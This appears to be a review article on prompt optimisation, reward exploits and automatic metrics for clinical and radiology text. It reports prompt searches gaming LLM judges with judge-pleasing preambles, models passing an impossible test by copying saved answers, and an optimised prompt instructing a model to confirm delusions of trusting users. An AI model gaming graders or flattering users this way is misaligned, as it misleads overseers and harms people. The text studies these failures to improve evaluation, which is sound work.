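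A fall in error from 0.96 to 0.92 looks like ordinary progress, unlike the row of zeros from Jo's car-wash scorer. Two simple rules would have stopped this prompt. The scoring program could count a missing rating as a failure instead of filling one in, and the search could reject any prompt that doesn't clearly beat the best constant rating. AutoPrompt's results on unbalanced data should also be compared with a single fixed answer.

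A faulty grader can also reject a good prompt. In another of Wahi's searches, a revised prompt asked for a list of findings. The task model returned correct findings in that form, but the scoring script expected a different data structure and crashed. Depending on how the rest of the program handled the crash, the run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0%.

### Copying the judge's vocabulary

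For the compliance work, the task model had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, pick out the offending words and explain the problem. It got a separate score for each part. An LLM judge scored the explanation by comparing it with a human reviewer's.

The judge sometimes marked sound explanations wrong. In one case, the task model and the reviewer both flagged a clause that set a revenue target. The model's explanation was that the contractor couldn't control revenue, and the reviewer's was that such a target belonged in another type of contract. The judge rejected the model's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

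The optimiser then changed the task prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding defects. The optimiser found these terms just by keeping the wording that scored better, as nothing in the record of earlier changes had pointed to them.

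Wahi describes the entire gain as camouflage, which slightly overstates the evidence. Precision didn't change, so the model got no better at finding defects, but precision doesn't measure the quality of the explanations. The judge had rejected at least one sound explanation because it lacked a phrase, so part of the gain may be credit the model already deserved, as with PRewrite's 15-word rule. Human ratings of the explanations before and after the change would settle this, but Wahi doesn't report any.

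The two percentages are also uncertain. Each compliance test had fewer than 20 cases, and no single number of cases below 20 can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates cover different sets of cases unless Wahi pooled several tests. The rise is large enough to be real, but tests this small can't measure its size reliably.

*PrefPO* independently reports that prompt optimisers can game the criteria used to evaluate them, and calls this prompt hacking. It also finds that existing methods can make prompts nearly 15 times as long as the originals or fill a third of them with repetition.

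### A wrong label that removed correct rules

The third failure came from faulty labels, not from the judge. A program converted human reviewers' comments into labels by searching each record for specific text. When that text was missing, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even if the reviewer had written that it broke the rules.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, but the labelling program had marked it compliant. The task model correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge marked the report as a false alarm because the report contradicted the label. The optimiser treated this as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The model's answers then matched the labels more often, but the prompt no longer included an instruction the model needed.

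In a single use of the model, the wrong label would have marked one correct answer as a mistake, but here it led the optimiser to remove a rule that applied to every later contract. More test cases from the same program might not reveal the problem, because they could contain the same labelling error, so catching it requires labels from a second source.

### Trying to fix the judge

A better judge is perhaps the obvious remedy, and Wahi's code judge needed improvement. It gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the service kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the same service 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it described this error handling as defensive.

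Wahi tried six versions of the judge's instructions on 54 codebases. The original matched the reference rating exactly on 25 of them. The next four versions, with changes that included tighter definitions and limits on the score for known defects, produced between 23 and 25 matches. The sixth kept the wording of the fifth but made the judge write its explanation before its rating, which raised the matches from 23 to 28 and cut the mean error from 0.72 to 0.57.

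The proposed reason is that a model that gives the number first then writes an explanation to justify it. This is plausible, but the final version beat the original by only three codebases in a single run. The reference ratings are also weaker than they look, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the codebases and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this lets a language model determine the right answers, which is what the paper argues against.

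The judge's instructions may have been overfitted to the 15 codebases on which Wahi tuned them. With these instructions, the judge matched the ratings for 12 of those 15 (80%), but only 28 of the full 54. If the 12 matches held, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the gap may come from the change of rater, since the engineers' ratings and the model's could differ in ways that affect the judge.

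Improving a judge's average agreement with people may not be enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a judge can agree well with people on ordinary outputs and still badly overrate a rare kind. Those outputs barely affect the average when someone tests the judge, but a search can make them common.

### Which checks helped

In Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts a small change to the prompt and a third reviews the draft. None of them can apply the change or see the held-out cases. A coordinating agent runs fixed checks, such as whether the prompt still asks for the required output format, and a failed check overrides the reviewer's approval. The agent then applies any approved change, reruns the tests and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

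Over about 50 rounds of search, Wahi counted 13 cases in which a check rejected or reversed a change.

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The new text told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many worked examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the rubric | 1 |
| A model passed an impossible test case | 1 |

The reviewer model had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading a prompt is a poor substitute for running it. But the search is also trying to raise the pass rate. Running each prompt and measuring its pass rate therefore catches changes that lower the score, but not changes that raise it by exploiting the grader. If explanations counted towards the pass rate, this check could not have stopped the preamble of preferred terms.

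Some of the other cases are less impressive than the total suggests. Both example-limit rejections happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples but the check allowed only one. Wahi also includes the placeholder incident in that total, but says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

One contract test was impossible to pass honestly because its official answer mistakenly treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. Some models still passed all 47 tests, including this one, by finding saved results from earlier runs and copying the answers. Without access to files, the same setup passed 32 of the 47, or 68.1%. On six sets of tests, models with access to saved answers scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

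Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. They are easy to add and can expose a leak that nobody anticipated, but they don't detect a prompt that merely suits the judge's biases. Removing access to the files is the stronger defence against copying because it prevents the leak.

The best evidence that a PROCTOR search made real progress comes from the largest set of tests, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about new cases, but the held-out gain is two contracts out of 19. An LLM judge graded both sets, so a bias in the judge could also have raised both scores.

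Most of the other tests had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each one only once, using a single family of models. Rerunning a test usually changed the result by at most one case, but on the smallest tests one case is more than ten percentage points. The report is therefore good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are or how much each check reduces them.

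### Three deliberately flawed rewards

In production, people discover a flaw in the reward only after something goes wrong. Biddulph and Carroll used three settings where they knew the flaws in advance, so they could measure the proxy reward and the intended reward separately.

| Setting | Task | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
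| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who describe false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE, then criticise the chain | Claiming that every link is sound, because an LLM grader reads the criticism |

They trained models on these rewards with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to store whatever strategy it finds. They also ran GEPA on the same rewards. A strategy that GEPA finds has to work through the text of the prompt, so they expected the prompt to state it in plain English.

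One prompt from the sycophancy setting described the exploit in enough detail for any reader to see how it worked and whom it would harm. It told the model to search its memories of the user for signs of trust. If the user consulted doctors or lawyers and checked facts, the model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a reaction to stress. If the user followed advice without review, the model should confirm the suspicion and support it with talk of surveillance and quantum technology.

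### How often the text revealed the exploit

To compare GEPA and reinforcement learning fairly, Biddulph and Carroll matched models that exploited the reward at similar rates. They checked whether GEPA's prompt described the exploit, and whether the model trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

In all three settings, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation also described it. The models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy setting, their reasoning sometimes expressed disbelief in the user's claims, but very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently. A monitor reading that reasoning could detect that a reply was insincere but miss that the model treated the two kinds of user differently.

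The settings in this comparison favoured GEPA because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, such as copying a hinted answer. Cheating on a programming test often takes planning, so it is more likely to show up in the model's reasoning. The results therefore support reading optimised prompts where reasoning is least informative, but are weaker evidence for doing so on tasks that need long plans.

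A search returns one prompt, which a person can read before anyone uses it. But reasoning appears one answer at a time, so a strategy that the model uses only on rare inputs may not show up until one arrives.

### Removing the instructions that exploit the reward

When an exploit is readable, it can be deleted from the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitising the prompt, and they had a language model do it. In the sycophancy example, they first used an automatic method to cut the parts of the prompt that didn't affect the reward. The language model then removed the instructions to classify users and to confirm the beliefs of trusting ones. The remaining instructions were to say when there was no scientific evidence, to draw on psychology and neuroscience, and to give advice in a professional tone.

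Across the experiments, sanitising the prompts generally made the model exploit the reward less often, lowered the proxy reward $\hat{J}$ and raised the intended reward $J$. These reward changes are the reverse of Wahi's sign of trouble. The prompts had contained useful advice as well as the exploit, and much of that advice survived.

A team that chooses prompts only by score would reject the sanitised version because it scores lower. To recognise that the lost points didn't reflect better output, the team needs either an independent measure of quality or a clear understanding of what the deleted instruction did.

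The prompt's text can also show how to repair the reward. If it tells the model to follow hints, the team can remove the hints from the questions. If it tells the model to praise its own word chains, the team can hide that commentary from the grader. Repairing the grader helps more than editing a single prompt, since another search with the same reward would probably find the same exploit. Singhal and colleagues made this kind of repair on PlanBench when they stopped accepting needlessly long plans.

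### What a readable prompt can leave out

GEPA adds to the prompt only what changes the score. If the task model already exploits the reward with the starting prompt, the new prompt doesn't need to describe the exploit. This happened in an early version of Word Chain. The user's request asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment of each phrase, but the model often wrote no criticism, even before the search began. Biddulph and Carroll had to ask for as many objections as possible to get an honest starting point. Testing a real reward this way may therefore require a model that doesn't already exploit it.

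Deleting the main instruction can also leave phrases that encourage the exploit. In a few cases, the sanitised prompt still caused some exploitation, though less than before. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". It didn't mention copying, but when a question came with a fake grading script that contained an answer, the model copied that answer more often. In the sycophancy setting, a leftover instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs. Worked examples of the exploit can also encourage it, even without any explanation. A team therefore needs to retest a sanitised prompt instead of judging it by reading it.

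In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing GEPA sample answers from the trained model narrowed the gap, even without that model's reasoning. But any part of the trained model's strategy that a prompt fails to reproduce may also go unexplained.

Biddulph and Carroll never got a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the optimiser to produce it. Other methods may call for more caution, because RLPrompt produced nonsense strings and Batorski and colleagues hid an instruction in readable prompts.

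Even a plainly worded exploit can look innocent. An instruction to deceive trusting users is obviously alarming, but the prompt Wahi's optimiser produced called only for a standard opening and certain technical terms. A reviewer could easily mistake that for a company's house style, and would need to see that the precision score hadn't changed to realise that the higher pass rate didn't reflect better work.

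## Clinical notes: what word-overlap scores missed

Wahi's contract searches used an LLM judge, which could give reasons for its verdicts. For clinical notes, researchers long relied on formulas that count the words a generated note shares with one a clinician wrote. In a 2023 experiment, an automatic search found prompts whose notes scored higher on these formulas than notes from a physician's prompts. When the physician edited the automatic prompts, the word-overlap score fell slightly, but the physician preferred the new notes in 75 of 100 cases.

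### What each formula counts

ROUGE-1 is the word-level F1 from the PRewrite experiments, $2PQ/(P+Q)$. $P$ is now the share of the generated words that appear in the reference, and $Q$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the generated text. ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L applies it to the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

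Suppose a clinician wrote "no evidence of pneumothorax", meaning no sign of a collapsed lung, and a model writes "evidence of pneumothorax". All three of the model's words are in the reference, so $P = 1$. They make up three of its four words, so $Q = 0.75$. The ROUGE-1 score is 0.86, although the model wrote the opposite of what the clinician did. Another model writes "no collapsed lung", which is correct but shares only the word "no" with the reference. Its $P$ is 1/3, its $Q$ is 1/4 and its score is 0.29.

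METEOR also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, and it lowers the score when the shared words come in a different order, as *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* explains. In its original form,

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PQ}{9P + Q}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of matched words and $c$ is the number of unbroken runs they form. The synonyms don't help here, because METEOR matches one word with one word and "pneumothorax" corresponds to two.

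UMLS-F1 compares medical concepts instead of words. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a catalogue that assigns one code to all the names for the same thing. A program called QuickUMLS finds catalogue terms in both texts, and UMLS-F1 is the F1 score between the two lists of codes.

The table shows the scores against "no evidence of pneumothorax". The last column assumes that the program picks out only the lung condition and gives both names for it the same code.

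| Generated text | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | UMLS-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evidence of pneumothorax | No | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 |
| no collapsed lung | Yes | 0.29 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |

UMLS-F1 handles synonyms but not negation. For each match, the version of QuickUMLS maintained by the medspacy team records the concept's code, its type, and how closely the text resembles the catalogue term, but not whether the note affirms or denies the condition. In medkit, another toolkit that includes QuickUMLS, a negation label has to come from a separate component.

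According to the National Library of Medicine's *Using MetaMap to Process Clinical Text*, negation matters far more in clinical text than in journal articles, and the library's MetaMap software can mark negated concepts. But *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a widely used set of doctor-patient conversations and notes, has a concept metric called MEDCON that also uses QuickUMLS. MEDCON therefore probably misses negation too.

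### A search that imitated reference notes

Yao, Jaafar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Clinicians Know How to Prompt?*, searched for prompts that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into one section of a clinical note. They covered 14 sections, such as medications and allergies, and used five training examples for each. Every search started from the same generic prompt and repeated three steps:

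1. The task model wrote the section from the conversation.
2. A second language model, the critic, read the prompt, the conversation, the generated text and the reference, then explained why the prompt had failed to produce the reference.
3. The critic used this advice to rewrite the prompt.

Unlike GEPA, this procedure has no step that rejects a revision for lowering the score. The critic was told to make the system able to reproduce the reference, and the metrics only measured the result. So the search aimed at much the same thing ROUGE measures, though it didn't exploit ROUGE directly.

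One licensed physician and two people with no medical background also revised the generic prompts by hand, using the training data. All three then edited the automatic prompts. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100, with GPT-4 as the task model.

| Prompt | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | UMLS-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 24.99 | 24.82 | 33.13 |
| Revised by the physician | 24.06 | 25.12 | 31.84 |
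| Revised by the laypeople | 23.87 | 23.32 | 31.88 |
| Automatic, GPT-3.5 as critic | 23.19 | 23.79 | 28.94 |
| Automatic, GPT-4 as critic | 30.00 | 26.35 | 35.27 |
| Automatic (GPT-4), then edited by the physician | 28.83 | 26.48 | 35.57 |
| Automatic (GPT-4), then edited by the laypeople | 28.28 | 24.25 | 32.68 |

The search needed a capable critic, since the prompts that GPT-3.5 revised scored below the generic one. With GPT-4 as critic, the automatic prompts had the highest ROUGE-1 score, almost six points above the physician's own. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model or search would do, but they are still useful as a test of the metrics.

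### Where the five points came from

The overall scores weight every section equally, so the 6 examples from emergency-department notes count as much as the 368 examples of family and social history. Four sections account for the whole ROUGE-1 gain over the generic prompt. Medications gained 24.7 points and allergies 14.2. Chief complaint (the reason for the visit) and diagnosis gained 22.1 and 8.9, though two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which of these sections is which. The changes in the other ten sections, including a 4.0-point drop in general history, add up to almost nothing. If every example counted equally, the overall gain would be about 2 points instead of 5.

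Yao and colleagues noticed that the automatic prompts tended to require fixed entries, such as "None" when the conversation contained no relevant information. If the reference for medications is "None", then "None" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 1, while "The patient takes no medications" gets 0 even though it means the same thing.

The section scores fit this account. A perfect one-word match scores 0 on ROUGE-2, because it contains no word pairs, and only 0.5 on METEOR, because $c$ and $m$ are both 1. One-word entries should therefore raise ROUGE-1 much more than the other metrics. In the medications section, the automatic prompt raised GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score from 19.8 to 44.5, while METEOR fell from 22.8 to 19.5 and UMLS-F1 rose only from 38.4 to 40.3. One layperson's prompt had a stronger effect of this kind on GPT-3.5, raising ROUGE-1 from 20.1 to 47.6 while ROUGE-2 fell from 7.5 to 4.9 and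 METEOR from 22.1 to 10.3. Much of the gain in this section therefore probably came from the form of the entries, as with PRewrite's 15-word rule.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how ROUGE can undervalue clinically sensible instructions. Yao and colleagues print successive prompts for the chief complaint and label two alternative versions of the third revision as good and bad. The bad version told the model to reflect any uncertainty in the conversation and to record accurately which symptoms the patient had denied. ROUGE-1 fell from 20.8 to 18.5 with this version and rose to 22.2 with the good one, which left out those instructions. METEOR rose by nearly the same amount with both. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the instruction about negation lowered the score. But a search that kept whichever prompt had the higher ROUGE-1 score would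 have discarded both instructions.

### What the physician's preference shows

Yao and colleagues compared notes from the automatic prompts with notes from the prompts the physician had edited, using 100 random cases. The physician preferred the edited version in 75 cases and the automatic one in 22, with no preference in 3. Their explanation is that the physician had removed repetitive formulas such as "None". That would lower ROUGE-1, which rewards matching the references' format, but leave UMLS-F1 nearly unchanged because the medical concepts stayed the same.

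This explains the preference better than it explains the lower ROUGE-1 score. With GPT-4, the physician's edits changed the scores for medications and allergies, where "None" is a natural entry, by less than 0.3 points. The largest fall was 9.2 points, in either chief complaint or diagnosis, followed by 6.3 in family and social history. A family history might well say "None", but a patient who comes to a doctor nearly always has a complaint, so other edits must have lowered the scores too.

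A split of 75 to 22 is far too wide to be luck. However, the rater was the physician who had edited the prompts, so the test mainly shows that one physician liked notes written to their own specification. Other doctors might have wanted to keep the explicit "None", because it shows that somebody considered the question. Nobody counted factual errors in the two sets of notes. Yao and colleagues conclude that the edits did not sacrifice quality, but their measure of factual accuracy, UMLS-F1, can't detect a missing "no".

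A much larger study of answers to clinical questions shows that preference and clinical accuracy are related but different. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blinded votes from more than 736 clinicians, who compared pairs of answers from 13 language models. For 5,168 pairs, the same clinician had also rated both answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answer was no more accurate than the other in 39.0% of these pairs and no less harmful in 46.0%. The answers' length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than their accuracy and harmlessness did.

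Elhassan and colleagues call preference a poor proxy for safety, but most of the cases behind that claim were ties. The preferred answer was less accurate in only 2.1% of pairs and more harmful in 4.0%. When clinicians saw a difference in accuracy, they preferred the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. The same clinician gave both the vote and the ratings, which may have increased the agreement between them. Calling completeness a surface feature is debatable, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous. On this evidence, the notes the physician preferred in the earlier experiment probably weren't less accurate, but the preference doesn't show that they were more accurate.

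### How well overlap scores match clinical quality

Other studies have compared the metrics with human ratings directly. The systematic review *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* lists rank correlations from one study of clinical summaries. A correlation of 1 means that the metric and the raters ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 means no relation between the rankings.

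| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| MEDCON | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

All of these are weak. MEDCON, which counts medical concepts, was only slightly better than ROUGE-L for correctness and was worse for completeness and conciseness.

The reference text can be a poor target too. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, studied the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They used language models to break the summaries for 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts and check each one against the earlier notes. The notes supported only 18.8% of them. The rest could include decisions made on the day of discharge, such as follow-up plans, which a model can't get from the earlier notes. A perfect summary of those notes would therefore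 contain less than a fifth of the facts in the reference.

Dua and colleagues then measured how far generated summaries agreed with the doctors' on each kind of fact. For summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.10 with agreement on the supported facts and at 0.49 with agreement on the unsupported ones. For a medical model, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.42. A prompt search that used ROUGE-L as its reward might therefore select instructions to guess at typical discharge plans. It could also penalise useful content, because more than half of the supported facts in Llama's summaries were missing from the doctors' versions. But agreement on the unsupported facts was very low throughout, so the higher correlations reflect differences between mostly poor matches.

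Researchers still use these metrics, with some justification. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (2026) scores notes with ROUGE-1 because key information such as drug names usually appears in exact terms, and because ROUGE can handle long notes without splitting them. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) averages seven metrics, including ROUGE and METEOR, to reduce the influence of any one of them, and adds two LLM judges. Averaging helps when the metrics make different mistakes, but it helps much less with a missing "no", because that hardly changes any of the overlap scores.

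A metric that is unreliable for single texts can still rank whole systems well, because random errors cancel out over many examples. *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* compared 28 systems on 2,800 answers to questions from 100 patients. BERTScore, measured against clinician-written answers, was a good substitute for human ratings when ranking the systems on how well they answered the questions. This is encouraging for prompt search, which also compares averages. But two versions of one prompt usually differ less than two separate systems, and a consistent bias, such as a preference for "None", doesn't cancel out.

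### LLM judges compared with clinicians

*MedHELM* (2025), a large medical benchmark, uses a jury of language models to score open-ended answers. It keeps ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary metrics because they match clinical judgement poorly. To test the jury, 20 clinicians scored a sample of the responses, with at least two clinicians for each one. Agreement between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and was higher than agreement between pairs of clinicians.

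*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges that scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. The researchers used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing, and compared the median of seven runs with the median of seven human raters. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an agreement of 0.818. It took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, while a person took ten minutes. On a second task, with 31 lists of diagnoses, agreement was 0.710.

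These figures combine several qualities into one number, which can hide systematic errors. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of German hospital texts that experts had already graded. They then examined how individual decisions would change if one of the better-performing judges replaced the experts. The judge gave a different rating in 57.2% of cases. When choosing between two discharge summaries, it picked a different winner 41.7% of the time.

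Ratings can differ often and still score high on agreement. Pakull and colleagues used a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, so on a five-point scale, a rating one point off still earns $1 - (1/4)^2$, or 94%, of full credit. By this measure, the judges scored between 0.62 and 0.87 on summaries of medical reports. But a prompt search often has to choose between prompts whose outputs differ by less than a point, so small errors matter if they favour one kind of output.

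Some of the errors were consistent in direction. On the report summaries, the judge rated accuracy 0.66 points too high on average and succinctness 1.31 points too high, while it rated thoroughness 0.48 points too low. A reward that adds up these ratings might lead a search to make notes longer than clinicians want. The experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in only 66.3%, so a search might also move notes towards a style that models rate more highly than doctors do. Detailed rules for each criterion made every model's ratings less accurate, but adding worked examples made most models' ratings more accurate. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

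Detecting specific errors comes closer to measuring clinical accuracy than rating a text's overall quality does. In letters to cancer patients, the most sensitive judge in the same study found 90% of the serious errors that experts had marked, but it also raised many false alarms. Someone has to check the alarms, and that check can be unreliable too. *One note in three* (2026) used an automatic system to look for omissions in notes from three AI scribes, products that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. A physician co-author reviewed 30 possible omissions and judged 29 of them genuine. The system itself had rejected nine of the 30, so the physician accepted at least eight of those. Either the system had been too strict, or a clinician who sees a claim that something is missing tends to agree. Including some false claims, where the note does contain the fact said to be missing,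 would help to tell these explanations apart.

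## Radiology reports: which automatic scores agree with radiologists

Radiologists have counted the errors in candidate chest X-ray reports, so researchers can check whether reports with higher automatic scores contain fewer errors. In a widely used test from 2023, four common metrics agreed with the radiologists about equally well. But the reports that scored highest on one metric contained nearly twice as many false findings as those that scored highest on another. The choice of metric therefore matters for prompt search, which keeps the highest-scoring prompts.

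### What each metric compares

All four metrics compare a candidate report with one that a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. BLEU measures shared phrases. Its two-word version is

$$\text{BLEU-2} = b\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference and $p_2$ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. If the candidate has only $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the penalty $b$ is $e^{1-r/c}$. For longer candidates, $b$ is 1.

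BERTScore matches words by their embeddings, so it can give credit for similar meaning. "No evidence of collapsed lung" can score well against "no pneumothorax seen". But *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns that it may also reward plausible but wrong statements. Words such as "left" and "right" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings tend to be similar.

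CheXbert is a program that checks a report for 14 observations, such as pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). To score a generated report against a radiologist's, researchers compare either the labels CheXbert assigns to them, using F1, or the vectors it computes for them. The labels don't record the side or size of a finding.

RadGraph extracts findings and body parts from a report and links them, for example "pneumothorax" to "right". RadGraph F1 averages the F1 scores for the extracted items and the links. RadGraph also labels each finding as present or absent, so RadGraph F1, unlike UMLS-F1, can detect a missing "no".

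The table shows how four candidates score against the reference "Large right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." We assume that both programs read every sentence correctly and that RadGraph finds five items and three links in the reference.

| Candidate | What is wrong | BLEU-2 | CheXbert label F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. | Side | 0.71 | 1 | 0.73 |
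| Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. | Severity | 0.82 | 1 | 0.73 |
| No pleural effusion. | Missed pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0 | 0.54 |
| There is a large pneumothorax on the right. No effusion. | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |

BLEU-2 gives the correct report the lowest score because that report shares no word pair with the reference. CheXbert labels give full marks to a report that gets the side or the size wrong, so a search that used them could tell the model never to mention side or size without lowering its score. RadGraph F1 ranks the correct report first, but it deducts the same amount for the wrong side as for the wrong size. The report that misses a possible emergency still gets more than half marks, and in a longer report with a dozen normal findings the omission would lower the score much less.

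### Counting errors by hand

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, describe 50 randomly chosen X-ray examinations from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. For each examination, they searched the reports of about 185,000 others and took the highest-scoring report on each of the four metrics. They used only the section that states the radiologist's conclusions. This produced 200 candidates, all real reports on other examinations.

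Six radiologists, who didn't know where the candidates came from, compared them with the reference reports. They counted six kinds of error:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't mention
- an omitted comparison with an earlier scan

They also marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

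The radiologists often disagreed about individual categories. For the reports with the top BLEU scores, *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives average correlations of −0.03 to 0.55 between two radiologists' counts. Yu and colleagues therefore compared the metrics with the average count of all six radiologists, which is steadier than any one radiologist's count.

### Kendall's tau, and the report that comes out on top

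Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of reports, the metric is right if it gives the higher score to the one with fewer errors. If $C$ pairs are right and $D$ are wrong among $n$ reports, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose four reports have 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors, and a metric scores them 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The metric misorders only one of the six pairs, the first two reports, so tau is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. A search that keeps the top-scoring candidate would choose the report with one error. If the scores were 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, tau would still be 0.67, but the search would choose the error-free report.

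Real error counts often tie, so researchers use a variant called tau-b. It divides $C - D$ by

$$\sqrt{(N - T_e)(N - T_s)}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $T_e$ is the number with equal error counts and $T_s$ is the number with equal scores.

The next table gives results from the team's first analysis, in 2022. Its last two columns cover only the 50 reports that scored highest on each row's metric.

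| Metric | Tau, all errors | Tau, significant errors | False findings per report | Significant false findings per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 | – | – |

RadGraph F1 and BLEU have almost the same tau for all errors, but the top BLEU reports contain nearly twice as many false findings as the top RadGraph F1 reports. The top CheXbert reports put a finding in the wrong place 0.23 times on average, compared with 0.11 for the top BLEU reports, as one might expect because CheXbert's labels don't include location.

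Picking the best-scoring report from a large collection resembles what a prompt search does, so the error counts of the top reports are probably a better guide to a search's results than tau is. One difference is that a search compares prompts by their average score over many X-rays, which evens out a metric's random mistakes but not a consistent bias.

A high tau on good reports also doesn't guarantee sensible scores for bad ones. The team scored five report-writing models and a baseline that returned a random patient's report. BLEU and RadGraph F1 put all five models above the baseline. BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, even though BERTScore had the highest tau of the four. The 200 candidates were all fairly close to their references, but a search that starts from a poor prompt may have to choose among much worse reports.

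### Combining metrics

The team also built a combined metric, RadCliQ, by fitting a formula to the radiologists' counts. In its first version,

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,B - 0.526\,G$$

where $B$ and $G$ are the BLEU and RadGraph F1 scores, measured in standard deviations from their averages. A report one standard deviation above average on both would have about 0.56 predicted errors.

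RadCliQ's tau was 0.522, slightly better than any single metric's, but the team measured it on the same 200 reports they had used to fit the formula, which favours it a little. The later version adds BERTScore and CheXbert similarity. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, it agreed with radiologists most closely, and RadGraph F1 was the best single metric.

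If a prompt made the model leave out whether each finding was on the left or right, BLEU, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ would all worsen. But neither RadCliQ nor any of the scores it combines distinguishes a missed emergency from a missed trivial finding.

### An LLM judge that counts errors

In *GREEN* (2024), Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues used a language model to count errors directly. They had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports using the six categories from the radiologists' test, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce its analyses. The score is

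$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

or 0 if nothing matches. In the pneumothorax example, each of the three faulty reports has one matched finding (no effusion) and one significant error, so each scores 0.5. The correct report scores 1. GREEN is therefore the first metric here to separate the correct report clearly from the others, but missing the pneumothorax costs no more than calling it small.

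The score also depends on how the judge counts matches and errors. If the pneumothorax on the wrong side counts as both, that report gets 0.67. *RadSEM* (2026) points out that such decisions depend on the judge model, its prompt and unstated conventions.

Ostmeier and colleagues recalculated tau for all errors on the same 200 reports.

| Score | Yu and colleagues | Ostmeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
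| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.49 |
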